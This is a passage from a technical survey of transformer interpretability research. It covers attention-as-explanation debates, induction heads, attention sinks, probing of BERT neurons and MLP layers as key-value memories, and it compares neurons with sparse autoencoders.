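Jain and Wallace's first objection, which Wiegreffe and Pinter found convincing, was that attention often disagrees with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by how strongly the prediction depended on them. On movie reviews, the rank correlation with a gradient-based measure averaged 0.37 in a recurrent network, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention layer.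 Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network lowers the correlation because its vector for one word can contain information about all the others. If they are right, BERT has the same problem from the second layer on.

Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights and found that the prediction often barely changed. Wiegreffe and Pinter answered that some of the tasks don't need attention. On one set of news articles, a model with equal weights on every word scored 0.960, against 0.964 with learned weights, so shuffling them could hardly have mattered. When the task was to identify diabetes from medical records, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

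The third objection rested on a search for adversarial attention weights. For each text, Jain and Wallace looked for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01, and they often found very different ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the search chooses the weights freely, whereas the model computes them with parameters it learned together with all its others. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

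They then trained entire models to copy the original predictions while using different attention weights. This worked on several tasks, which they accept as a warning to anyone looking for the one true explanation. However, the alternative weights were usually less informative. When they supplied fixed weights to a simple classifier that processes words one at a time, it scored 0.905 on movie reviews with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with adversarial ones. (On records of anemia, the adversarial weights did just as well as the originals.)

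The fairest reading is that learned weights carry real information about which words matter, but can't establish why a model made a particular prediction.

Clark and colleagues wanted to know what BERT had learned, and a head that tracks direct objects is informative about that even if a particular prediction doesn't depend on it. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends that anyone who wants to know which words drove a prediction use methods designed to measure that.

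### A head study beside an MLP probe

| | Head study | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | A weight between two tokens | Neuron activations at one token |
| Units in BERT-base | 144 heads | 36,864 neurons |
| Labels | Only to score heads against a known relation | To train and test the probe |
| Typical baseline | A word at a fixed distance | Random labels |
| Can miss | What the head copies, and properties of a single token or a whole text | Which tokens belong together, and where the information came from |

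In "the dog chased the ball", head 8-10 can link "ball" to "chased". A probe on the neurons at "ball" might detect that the word is a direct object, but not which verb it belongs to. The probe has the advantage for a feature such as "this text is in French", because no pair of tokens corresponds to it. Studies of BERT's heads mostly looked for relations between words, which attention weights can show but single activations can't, so they are weak evidence about whether the MLP is the main site of feature extraction.

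### Induction heads

The best-known heads in decoder-only models continue repeated text. Suppose "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text and "Ada" appears again later. At "Lovelace", a head in an early layer attends to the previous token and copies "Ada" into the vector at "Lovelace". At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer uses that copy to find "Lovelace", attends to it and raises its score as the next token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, call this second head an induction head. They define an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token and makes that token more likely. This test needs no human labels because the repeated sequence determines the correct next token.

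Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence that induction heads help small models use earlier text, but mainly correlational evidence for large ones. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B (roughly 30 of 1,024) put an average weight of at least 0.3 on the correct token, with the highest scores reaching 0.98. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified another type of induction head that copies whole words or concepts. When they ablated the heads that copy single tokens, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

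BERT's previous-token heads resemble the first half of this mechanism, but the second half fits BERT's training task less well. A decoder can match the current token and predict the next, whereas at a masked position BERT doesn't know the token and would have to match the neighboring tokens instead.

### The first token

Attention to SEP has a close counterpart in Llama, where many heads attend mostly to the first token, usually a start-of-text token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of heads putting an average weight of at least 0.8 on that token was 46% in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, and the paper cites BERT's no-op as an early observation of the same phenomenon.

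A head in Gemma 7B works much like BERT's head 8-10. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it. Otherwise it attends to the start token, whose value vector is very short, so the head adds almost nothing.

A sink can be essential even if it contributes little. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with the start token always first. Removing that token raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. They argue that sinks prevent too much mixing of information between tokens. In Gemma 7B, changing one word altered the other tokens' vectors more when the start token was missing.

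Some heads that attend to a sink still contribute to the model's output. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink in image models that look alike in attention maps. Some contribute almost nothing, while others send the same substantial vector to many positions. In language models that also process other media, *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that removing heads with similarly high attention to sinks could either help or hurt performance. Attention to the first token is therefore not enough reason to prune a head.

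The position of the sink depends on the architecture. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that in a decoder, the first token is the only one that every position can attend to, and it receives nothing from the others. BERT has no such asymmetry. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes earlier findings on models that generate text by filling in masks and, like BERT, attend to context on both sides. In these models, the sinks move during generation, and blocking the strongest ones causes only small losses.

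### Grammar with only earlier words

A decoder can't directly copy most of BERT's grammatical heads, because its tokens can't attend to later ones. Judging by the fixed distance that best predicts each relation, attention goes mainly to a later token in ten of the 14 relations that Clark and colleagues list. In Llama, for example, "the" can't attend to "cat" in "the cat". The restriction doesn't rule out heads that link a direct object to an earlier verb, or a mention to a previous one.

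Decoders develop grammatical heads within this limit. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) adapted the method used on BERT to GPT-2 and Pythia models and found that attention patterns matching grammatical relations emerge quickly, early in training. In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) found heads specialized for function words, such as "the" and "of", in small GPT-2 models they trained on English.

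The evidence for Llama comes from interventions. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) replaced the outputs of single heads during translation and measured the effect on the next token. In Llama 3 8B, control over the translation's syntax appeared to be concentrated in one head in layer 14, which also had a weaker effect on the choice of language. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) removed 34 heads from Llama 3.1 8B that appeared to map objects to their categories. Accuracy on that task fell from 74% to 66%, compared with 75% after removing random heads. These experiments are better evidence of what heads do than attention maps are, but they don't test whether Llama has a head that finds the verb for a direct object as reliably as BERT's head 8-10.

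## Linguistic neurons in BERT

Attention maps don't show properties of single words, such as whether a noun is plural. To find these properties, researchers trained probes on BERT's vectors and looked at which coordinates the probes relied on. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) did this for BERT-base and three other models. It calls any dimension of a layer's output a neuron, so its 9,984 BERT "neurons" are hidden-state dimensions (768 for each of the 12 layers and 768 for the embeddings) and include none of BERT's MLP neurons.

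### Ranking dimensions by their weight in a probe

Durrani and colleagues joined each word's 13 vectors into one list of 9,984 values and trained a linear classifier on these lists for each of four tasks. Part-of-speech tagging separates nouns from verbs and singular nouns from plural ones. Semantic tagging labels meanings, such as locations and events. Chunking finds where phrases begin and end. Supertagging, which comes close to parsing the sentence, gives each word a label for how it combines with its neighbors. The label for "chased", for example, shows that it takes a subject on its left and an object on its right.

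The classifier minimizes

−Σ log P(correct label) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

where θ stands for its weights. Statisticians call this pair of penalties an elastic net. The absolute-value penalty pushes many weights to zero, so the probe relies on few dimensions. The squared penalty spreads weight over dimensions that carry the same information. Suppose two dimensions are copies of each other and the probe needs a total weight of 2. The split (1, 1) costs as much as (2, 0) under the absolute-value penalty, but only half as much under the squared one. Without the squared penalty, the probe might pick one copy arbitrarily, and the ranking would miss the other.

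To rank the dimensions, the researchers sorted each label's weights by absolute size and took the largest until these made up a small share of the total. They raised that share until the combined set for all labels reached the size they wanted. To find a minimal set, they retrained the probe on the top-ranked dimensions, adding 1% at a time, until its accuracy came within half a point of the full probe's.

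| Task (BERT-base) | Accuracy, all dimensions | Minimal set | Accuracy, minimal set | Selectivity, all | Selectivity, minimal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 96.04% | 400 (4%) | 95.86% | 14.45 | 31.68 |
| Semantic tags | 92.09% | 400 (4%) | 92.12% | 5.77 | 27.17 |
| Chunking | 95.01% | 1,000 (10%) | 94.99% | 16.30 | 29.19 |
| Supertagging | 92.16% | 1,500 (15%) | 92.36% | 7.33 | 15.06 |

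Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels. On the part-of-speech control task, the full probe scored about 82% and the 400-dimension probe about 64%, so the smaller probe memorizes less.

The information is less concentrated than the 4% figure suggests. Each layer updates the same 768 coordinates, so the 13 vectors repeat much of their content. The 400 dimensions are also more than half the width of a single layer.

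The contrast between 400 and 1,500 dimensions is also less firm than it looks. When Durrani and colleagues allowed a loss of about two points, the supertagging probe needed only 698 dimensions and scored 91.73%, still less than half a point below the full probe. Supertagging may also need more dimensions partly because it has far more labels than part-of-speech tagging and the method selects dimensions label by label. The number of labels can't explain the whole difference, since chunking has fewer labels than part-of-speech tagging and still needed 1,000 dimensions. Syntax is probably more spread out than word class in BERT, but by less than the gap between 400 and 1,500 suggests.

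There were differences within tasks too. Interjections and the word "to" needed few dimensions, while plural proper nouns needed many.

### A different picture in XLNet

XLNet-base has the same number and width of layers as BERT-base, but it is trained to predict words one after another in a random order. Its minimal sets were the same size as BERT's for all four tasks, but their composition differed. The top dimensions for parts of speech came from every layer in BERT, but in XLNet they came mostly from the lower layers and never from the embeddings. Each label also had fewer dimensions in XLNet, because labels shared them less. Durrani and colleagues conclude that XLNet is more localized than BERT.

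Their ablations complicate this. They kept 20% of the dimensions and set the rest to zero in the probe's input, without retraining the probe. When they kept the lowest-ranked 20%, part-of-speech accuracy was 45% for XLNet and 17% for BERT, so a good deal of the information in XLNet lay outside its top dimensions. On semantic tags, XLNet scored lower than BERT, at 25% compared with 59%. XLNet also encodes word positions differently from BERT, so the training objective may not be the only cause of the differences. The comparison is still a reason to be cautious about generalizing from BERT, because the arrangement of linguistic information differed between two models of the same shape.

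### A good ranking or a good probe

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) criticized this line of work, to which Belinkov had contributed as a coauthor of the Durrani study. Its first objection was that the same probe both ranks the neurons and tests the ranking, so high accuracy might mean that the ranking is good or only that the probe is good.

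They separated the two by giving each probe the other's ranking. One probe was linear, like Durrani's, and the other assumed that each dimension follows a normal distribution. They tested both on 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in a multilingual version of BERT. In slightly over half of the combinations, one probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking. The normal-distribution probe was often more accurate, but it had lower selectivity, which suggests that it was memorizing words.

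This comparison mostly supports Durrani's method. The linear probe was more selective and more stable than the other probe, and in most combinations its top-ranked dimensions beat random ones. However, when limited to a few dimensions, the linear probe did better with the other probe's ranking than with its own. The sizes of the minimal sets in BERT are therefore upper limits, and a better ranking might find smaller sets.

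### Information that the model uses

The second objection was that a probe can find information the model doesn't use. Durrani and colleagues had removed dimensions only from the probe's input, which doesn't change BERT's behavior. Antverg and Belinkov changed the dimensions inside the model and checked which word it then produced at that position.

In most combinations, setting about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, had no effect on the output. When errors appeared, the model mostly produced punctuation or common words such as "and".

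Shifting the dimensions worked much better. Let q(z) be the average vector of words with the value z, such as feminine gender. To turn a feminine word into a masculine one, the researchers changed each selected dimension k to

h_k + α_k · (q_k(masculine) − q_k(feminine))

where α_k falls from 8 for the top-ranked dimension to 0 for the lowest. A successful shift changes the attribute but keeps the dictionary form, as when "makes" becomes "made". For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 dimensions succeeded on 37% of words and caused errors on 49% in total. Zeroing the same number succeeded on none and caused errors on 1%.

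The failure of zeroing is therefore poor evidence that the dimensions are irrelevant, since other dimensions may carry the same information. Shifting by a factor of up to 8 pushes some dimensions far outside their usual range, so its success shows that later layers respond to these dimensions, but not that they depend on them in ordinary text. The sentences also contained no masked words, so the model only had to repeat a word it could see.

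The best ranking for shifting usually came from sorting dimensions by how much their average value differs between labels, without using a probe. This ranking usually did worse than the other two on probe accuracy. For Spanish gender in layer 2, its top 50 dimensions gave the 37% above, compared with 29% for the linear probe's top 50. Encoded and used information overlap, but a ranking that is good for finding one can be mediocre for finding the other.

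### The interpretability illusion

Another way to interpret a unit is to read the sentences that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can be very misleading, because a unit's apparent meaning can change with the dataset. They examined dimensions of BERT-base's last layer at the special token that opens each input, using 624,712 sentences from four datasets. Among questions from the website Quora, dimension 221 was most active on those about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events. Its top sentences from novels described people taking documents, cards or radios out of a bag or pocket.

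Two annotators looked at the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 randomly chosen dimensions, using one dataset per dimension. Both found a pattern in 80% of cases. They found one in only 14% of randomly drawn sets of sentences, so most of the patterns were real properties of the top sentences. But across the four datasets, each dimension had 2.5 different patterns on average.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. The four datasets occupy different regions of the space, and similar sentences lie close together within each region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbors with a common topic, even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic. Annotators also differed a lot in how readily they saw patterns.

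Random directions produced patterns in 82% of cases, about as often as single dimensions. This is expected of coordinates without a strong privileged basis, so the study can't show whether the illusion affects MLP neurons.

The study did find some stable meanings. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by a dimension's value and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. By chance, about one word-dimension pair in 60 would show such a trend on a single dataset, and one in 13 million would show it on all four datasets. The researchers found it on all four for 1.9% of pairs. Many of the words in these pairs were common verbs and pronouns.

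*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion is less likely in its study of decoders, because neurons that predict one particular next token should behave more consistently and because its corpus is mixed. But it acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum activation only in one kind of text.

The criticism applies less directly to Durrani and colleagues, who used labeled words rather than interpreting top-activating sentences. But they trained and tested each probe on text from the same corpus, so their 400 dimensions might not work as well on novels as on the news text of the part-of-speech corpus.

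### Grammar units in decoder-only models

Several studies from 2025 looked for grammar units in decoders and then intervened on them, but they measured different kinds of units. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) used hidden-state dimensions, as Durrani had, in seven models including Llama-3.2-3B. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller, 2025) used the dimensions of the vectors that attention and MLP sublayers add to the residual stream, in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models.

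Only two of the studies looked inside the MLP. A gated neuron computes two values from its input and combines them, and each study measured a different one. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) measured the gate values, which SiLU is applied to, in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler, 2025) measured the up values in Llama-3-8B.

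| Study | How it chose units | Intervention | Effect | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | Top 1% by response to grammatical errors | Set to zero | Grammar accuracy falls by 7.61 points | Random units: 1.68 points |
| Sankaranarayanan and colleagues | Top 1% by estimated effect on the answer | Set to mean | Larger fall on the type of grammar the units came from | Random units: smaller fall, if any |
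| Kong and colleagues | Top 1% by unusual distribution of gate values | Negative gate values set to zero | Large fall in grammar accuracy | 20–50% of other neurons: grammar largely intact |
| Saki Norouzi and colleagues | 1.1% by attribution and link to a word class | Switched off | Next word changes class in 41.2% of cases | Random units: 3.6% |

Kryvosheieva and colleagues used BLiMP, which has 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. The sentences in a pair differ minimally, and the model should give the grammatical one a higher probability. For each phenomenon, the dimensions they selected using one half of the pairs overlapped by 63–95% with those selected using the other half, so the selection is reliable. The causal evidence is weaker, because when they set dimensions to a mean value instead of zero, the average drop was 7.88 points for the selected dimensions and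 5.82 for random ones. The effect of zeroing also varied by model, from 0.76 points in DeepSeek to 20.91 in Gemma.

The 41.2% that Saki Norouzi and colleagues report doesn't establish that the neurons specialize in grammar. They selected neurons with a large influence on the model's predictions, and switching those off may damage prediction in general. A random control doesn't rule this out, and they didn't test other abilities. They also trained a classifier that identified the class of the next word with 91% accuracy from 97 neurons in the last layer. The classifier's inputs recorded which neurons had contributed most to the model's prediction, so the inputs already depended on the predicted word.

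Kong and colleagues dealt with this problem much better. They picked neurons without using grammar, by how far the distribution of their gate values departed from a normal curve. Such neurons often give very different values to similar inputs. SiLU preserves some of these differences even below zero, since it turns −1 into −0.27 and −6 into −0.01. They removed only the negative values from the top 1% of neurons by this measure, then did the same to a larger group of other neurons, chosen to do equal damage to general text prediction. In Llama, the intervention on the top 1% did more harm to grammar. On eight tests of other abilities, it raised the error rate by about 4 points, compared with 11 for the larger group. This is the best evidence among these studies that a small set of MLP neurons in a decoder is especially important for grammar.

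Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared ordinary sentence structure with artificial rules based on word position, such as always inserting "doesn't" as the fifth word. The model saw ten examples and had to judge a new sentence. To find the important dimensions, they estimated how the score for the right answer would change if a dimension took its value from a version of the sentence with the opposite answer:

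effect ≈ (slope of the score in z) × (z in the other sentence − z)

In Llama 3.1, Mistral and the larger of two Qwen models, ablating the dimensions for ordinary structure mainly hurt judgments of ordinary structure. Those dimensions also mattered when the sentences consisted of invented words, so they don't just respond to familiar vocabulary. The effects were not selective in Llama 2 or the smaller Qwen model.

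### Morphology and syntax in decoders

None of these studies shows whether a decoder needs more units for syntax than for morphology, as BERT seemed to. Their selected sets contained about 1% of units for every phenomenon, whereas Durrani and colleagues let the size vary with the task. Li and Subramani's probes identified English inflections about as accurately from Gemma-2-2B (86–99%, depending on the inflection) as from BERT-base (91–99%). But the probes used whole vectors, so these accuracies don't show how many dimensions carry the information.

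Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that different tests of agreement between determiners and nouns, as in "these books", shared 69% of their selected dimensions on average. Tests of subject-verb agreement shared 40%. Tests in some other categories of grammar shared very few, and no dimension was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena. Agreement therefore looks like a partly unified function, while syntax as a whole doesn't. But the overlap between different kinds of agreement was only 15–23%, and the overlap between agreement and a control that swapped words without breaking the grammar was 13%.

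The order in which layers encode linguistic properties doesn't fully carry over to decoders. In the models other than BERT, Durrani and colleagues found word class mostly in lower layers and syntax in higher ones. In decoders, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found the dimensions for subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement mainly in the last layers, and those for several more complex constructions in the first. A likely reason is that Durrani's probes identified the word the model was reading, whereas a decoder has to choose the form of the next word. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) fits this explanation, as it found neurons for a noun's number in middle layers and for the upcoming verb's number in very late ones. However, Kong and colleagues damaged grammar, including subject-verb agreement, most when they intervened in the earliest layers. Damage there also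 affects the input to all later layers, so the two results may be compatible.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also compared the outputs of the MLP and attention sublayers. Agreement mostly involved dimensions of MLP outputs, while constructions that link distant words, such as a question word and the gap it fills, mostly involved attention outputs. This supports the view that the two sublayers handle different parts of grammar, with the MLP more important for local relations.

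The share of grammar neurons varies a lot even among decoders. *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (2025) looked for MLP neurons that track the rhythm of phrases and sentences. These made up at most 11% of neurons in Llama 2 and 4.5% in Llama 3.1, compared with 27% in Gemma and 22% in Gemma 2. They were concentrated in later layers in Llama and in early layers in Gemma.

Counting units may also miss structure that isn't aligned with individual units. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) found separate subspaces for syntax and meaning throughout the layers of Pythia 410M, after a transformation that mixes the original coordinates. So a model could keep syntax well separated from meaning even if syntax appears to be spread over many individual dimensions.

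## Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that an MLP neuron's input weights act as a key, which activates the neuron when it matches a pattern in the text, and that its output vector acts as a value, which makes certain next tokens more likely. Researchers still use this account, for example in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026). Geva and colleagues tested it on a left-to-right language model, so the most common reading of MLPs in decoder-only models did not come from BERT. The claim that single neurons express particular facts did. Geva and colleagues expected their account to hold for BERT as well, but left that for future work.

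### The formula

A neural memory stores pairs of vectors, each with a key k_i and a value v_i. It compares an input x with every key and returns a weighted average of the values:

Memory(x) = Σ_i p_i v_i, where p_i = exp(k_i · x) / Σ_j exp(k_j · x)

The MLP's formula has almost the same form if we leave out the biases and write k_i for a neuron's input weights:

MLP(x) = Σ_i f(k_i · x) v_i

The only difference is that the memory uses softmax where the MLP uses a function such as ReLU. Suppose three keys have scores of 2, 1 and −2 for an input. Softmax gives them weights of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, while ReLU gives 2, 1 and 0. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a higher score for one key lowers the weights of the others. ReLU computes each weight independently, and the layer adds nothing if no key has a positive score.

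Describing an MLP as a key-value memory only changes the notation, and the description fits BERT's MLP equally well. The empirical claim is that training produces keys that match recognizable patterns and values that predict what comes next.

### What activates the keys

Geva and colleagues used a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters that Baevski and Auli had trained on Wikipedia articles. The model uses ReLU and has 4,096 neurons per layer, or 65,536 in total. Geva and colleagues picked ten neurons per layer at random and computed each one's activation on every sentence opening in the training data, such as "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". Graduate students in language processing then read the 25 openings that activated each neuron most strongly. They noted any pattern that occurred in at least three of these openings and labeled it shallow (such as a shared last word) or semantic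 (such as a shared topic).

The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 keys, with an average of 3.6 per key. Between 65% and 80% of the openings fit some pattern. A key in layer 1 matched text ending in "substitutes", one in layer 6 matched military text ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 matched text about TV shows. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9 and semantic ones in layers 10 to 16. Deleting the last token of an opening also changed the activation less in the upper layers than in the lower ones. This supports the division without relying on human judgments of what counts as a pattern.

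Finding a pattern for every key is a weaker result than it sounds, because a pattern only had to appear in three openings out of 25. The average of 3.6 patterns per key also suggests that many keys match several things. The keys were also not compared with random directions, which looked as meaningful as single dimensions in BERT's hidden states. *MemoryLLM* (2026) adds that a key in a middle layer is compared with a vector that already mixes in a lot of context, so researchers can't easily map it back to the input tokens.

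### What the values promote

Geva and colleagues interpreted each value by multiplying it by the matrix that produces the model's final token scores. They checked whether the top-scoring token was the actual next token in the text that activated the neuron most. This almost never happened in layers 1 to 10, but the agreement rate rose to 3.5% in later layers. A random guess from the vocabulary would be right 0.0004% of the time. This is a very weak baseline because some words are far more common than others. Pairing each key with another neuron's value would have been a fairer control.

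Some neurons fit the account very well. The value vector of one neuron in layer 15 favored "part", which was the next token in 92% of the 50 texts that activated the neuron most strongly, as in "owing in large part". The low agreement in the early layers may partly be due to the method, which assumes that all layers represent tokens in the same way as the last one.

The layer as a whole behaves less like a memory that looks up a stored answer. On new text, 10–50% of a layer's neurons were active at a time. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top output token was not the top token of any single value.

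Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, revised the account: a value promotes a concept, in the form of a set of related tokens, rather than one particular next token. If e_w is the vector that the final matrix uses to score token w, a neuron with activation a_i multiplies that token's probability, before rescaling, by

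exp(a_i · (e_w · v_i))

If the exponent is 0.7 for "tea" and 0 for "car", the probability of "tea" relative to "car" roughly doubles. The value determines which tokens become more likely, and the activation determines by how much.

This time, annotators read the 30 tokens that each value promoted most, for 160 values from the same Wikipedia model and 120 from GPT-2. In the Wikipedia model, 55.1% of these tokens belonged to a recognizable group, compared with 22.7% for random vectors. In GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%. One GPT-2 value promoted "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Such groups appeared in all layers, including the early ones where the 2020 test had shown almost no agreement.

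The random baseline makes this better evidence than the 2020 labels. The study also supports neurons as the unit of analysis, because the output of a whole layer was harder to interpret than single values. Excluding groups of punctuation and very common words, 11.8% of the top tokens for GPT-2's layer outputs belonged to a group, compared with 36.7% for its values.

Geva and colleagues also changed GPT-2's behavior through its values. They chose ten that promoted words such as "safe" and "thank" and fixed those neurons' activations at 3. On prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, although the model also became somewhat worse at predicting text. The experiment shows that the values can influence the output, but it doesn't show when the neurons would normally be active. Geva and colleagues studied only decoder-only models and listed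 encoder-only models such as RoBERTa as a case that still needed checking.

### Keys and values in gated MLPs

The key-value account needs some changes for Llama and Qwen, whose neurons are gated. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that a gated neuron has two input vectors, and so two keys rather than one. Its activation can also be strongly negative, and the neuron then subtracts its value instead of adding it. The same neuron can therefore promote a group of tokens in one context and suppress them in another.

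Most neurons also seem to mix several concepts, so a typical key probably represents several patterns rather than one. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split a neuron's weight vector into directions that each affect a small set of tokens strongly and most others very little. They had a language model describe each direction and write texts to match the description. In layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 71% of the descriptions produced texts that activated the neuron more than neutral texts did, compared with at most 49% of descriptions based on SAE features and 25% of random ones.

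The split between keys and values is also useful for describing features that aren't neurons. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that descriptions were more faithful when they drew on both the texts that activate a feature and the feature's effect on the output.

### Dead, n-gram and positional neurons

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found neurons that fit the memory account less well. They studied OPT, a family of decoder-only models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired across more than 20 million tokens of varied text, including Wikipedia, mathematics and code. These dead neurons were all in the first half of the network. Their keys may match nothing, or only patterns too rare to occur in the sample.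 In either case, these layers regularly detect far fewer patterns than they have neurons.

Many of the other neurons in the first half detect single tokens or n-grams (short sequences of tokens). Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a token detector if it fired at least 95% of the time on each of up to five tokens, and those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity. The largest model has 5,351 token detectors. One fires on forms of "weather", promotes "patterns" and "conditions", and suppresses "weather" itself. More than 80% of the detectors suppress the token that triggers them, presumably because the model has to replace the current token with a prediction of the next one. This mostly fits the key-value account, but it shows that researchers should look at the tokens a value suppresses as well as those it promotes.

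Gated models may do this later in the network. Gerstner and Schütze examined 12 of them, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, and found that in all 12, neurons in early and middle layers tend to add more of the direction they detect, while those in the last layers tend to remove it. However, they compared the weights of all neurons, so token detectors could be an exception.

Positional neurons are a clearer problem for the account. They fire at certain positions regardless of what the text is about. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten such neurons fire over evenly shifted ranges that together cover every position. Their keys match no textual pattern, and their values don't seem to favor any meaningful set of tokens. Voita and colleagues conclude that the role of MLP layers is still poorly understood. Since they also confirmed the account for some neurons, it probably describes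 one common use of the MLP but not every use.

It is unclear how much of this holds for Llama, which, unlike OPT, does not add a position vector to each token's embedding. Voita and colleagues did find positional neurons in a small model they trained without position vectors, but none with the repeating ranges.

The OPT model with 350 million parameters is an exception. It had no dead neurons, and its neurons were not selective for a few tokens. It is also the only OPT model that normalizes after each sublayer, as BERT does, and Voita and colleagues suspect that this explains the difference. If they are right, BERT and Llama could differ in how selective their neurons are even if both had the same training task.

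### When a neuron counts as inactive

It is easy to tell whether a ReLU neuron ever fires, because its activation is exactly zero when it is inactive. With GELU or SiLU, an inactive neuron's activation is almost always a small nonzero number, so the neuron still contributes a little. In *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (2026), 85.7% of activations were exactly zero with squared ReLU, compared with about 0.00000118% with SwiGLU, the gated function in Llama.

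For activation functions other than ReLU, researchers therefore have to choose a threshold for calling a neuron dead. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, called a neuron dead if its activation stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 on all their data. In the first layer, 21.51% of neurons were dead in Phi-2, which uses GELU, but only 0.05% in Llama-2-7B and none in two Qwen 2.5 models. For OPT-6.7B, where they required exact zeros, the figure was 23.35%. These numbers depend on the threshold, and a small activation can still matter if the neuron's output vector is long.

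Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, avoid a fixed threshold by measuring the effect on performance. They keep the largest activations for each token, set the rest to zero, and find the highest share of zeros at which the model retains 99% of its performance. In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, this share tends to grow with model size. The share reflects how many neurons the model needs for a typical token, but not whether some neurons are never needed, because different tokens can rely on different neurons.

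### Memories compared with sparse autoencoders

If neurons are already readable memories, researchers may not need to train SAEs to find features. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, using GPT-2, Pythia-70M, Llama-3.1-8B and the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They treated each neuron as a feature and scored the neurons with SAEBench, a set of tests designed for SAEs. They compared the neurons with SAEs trained to reconstruct the output of the same MLP layers. The table shows scores for layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, including a version that kept only the ten strongest neurons for each token and a baseline with random weights.

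| Test | SAE | All neurons | Ten strongest | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe on a few features | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.832 | 0.837 |
| Predicting activations from a description | 0.817 | 0.751 | 0.807 | 0.656 |
| Splitting one concept over several features (lower is better) | 0.097 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Changing one attribute of an entity | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.006 | – |
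| Leaving its other attributes unchanged | 0.993 | 0.955 | 0.954 | – |
| Removing a misleading correlation | 0.219 | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.053 |

Several of these tests provide little information about either method. The probe was almost as accurate on a model with random weights as on a trained one. Edits left other attributes unchanged over 95% of the time, but they almost never changed the attribute they targeted. The test with descriptions is more informative, and in it the SAE clearly outperformed the full set of neurons. Keeping only the ten strongest neurons nearly closed the gap, but those ten account for 24% of the variance in the layer's output, compared with 59% for the SAE. The SAE also did much better at removing misleading correlations, though Ye and colleagues warn that this score is unstable.

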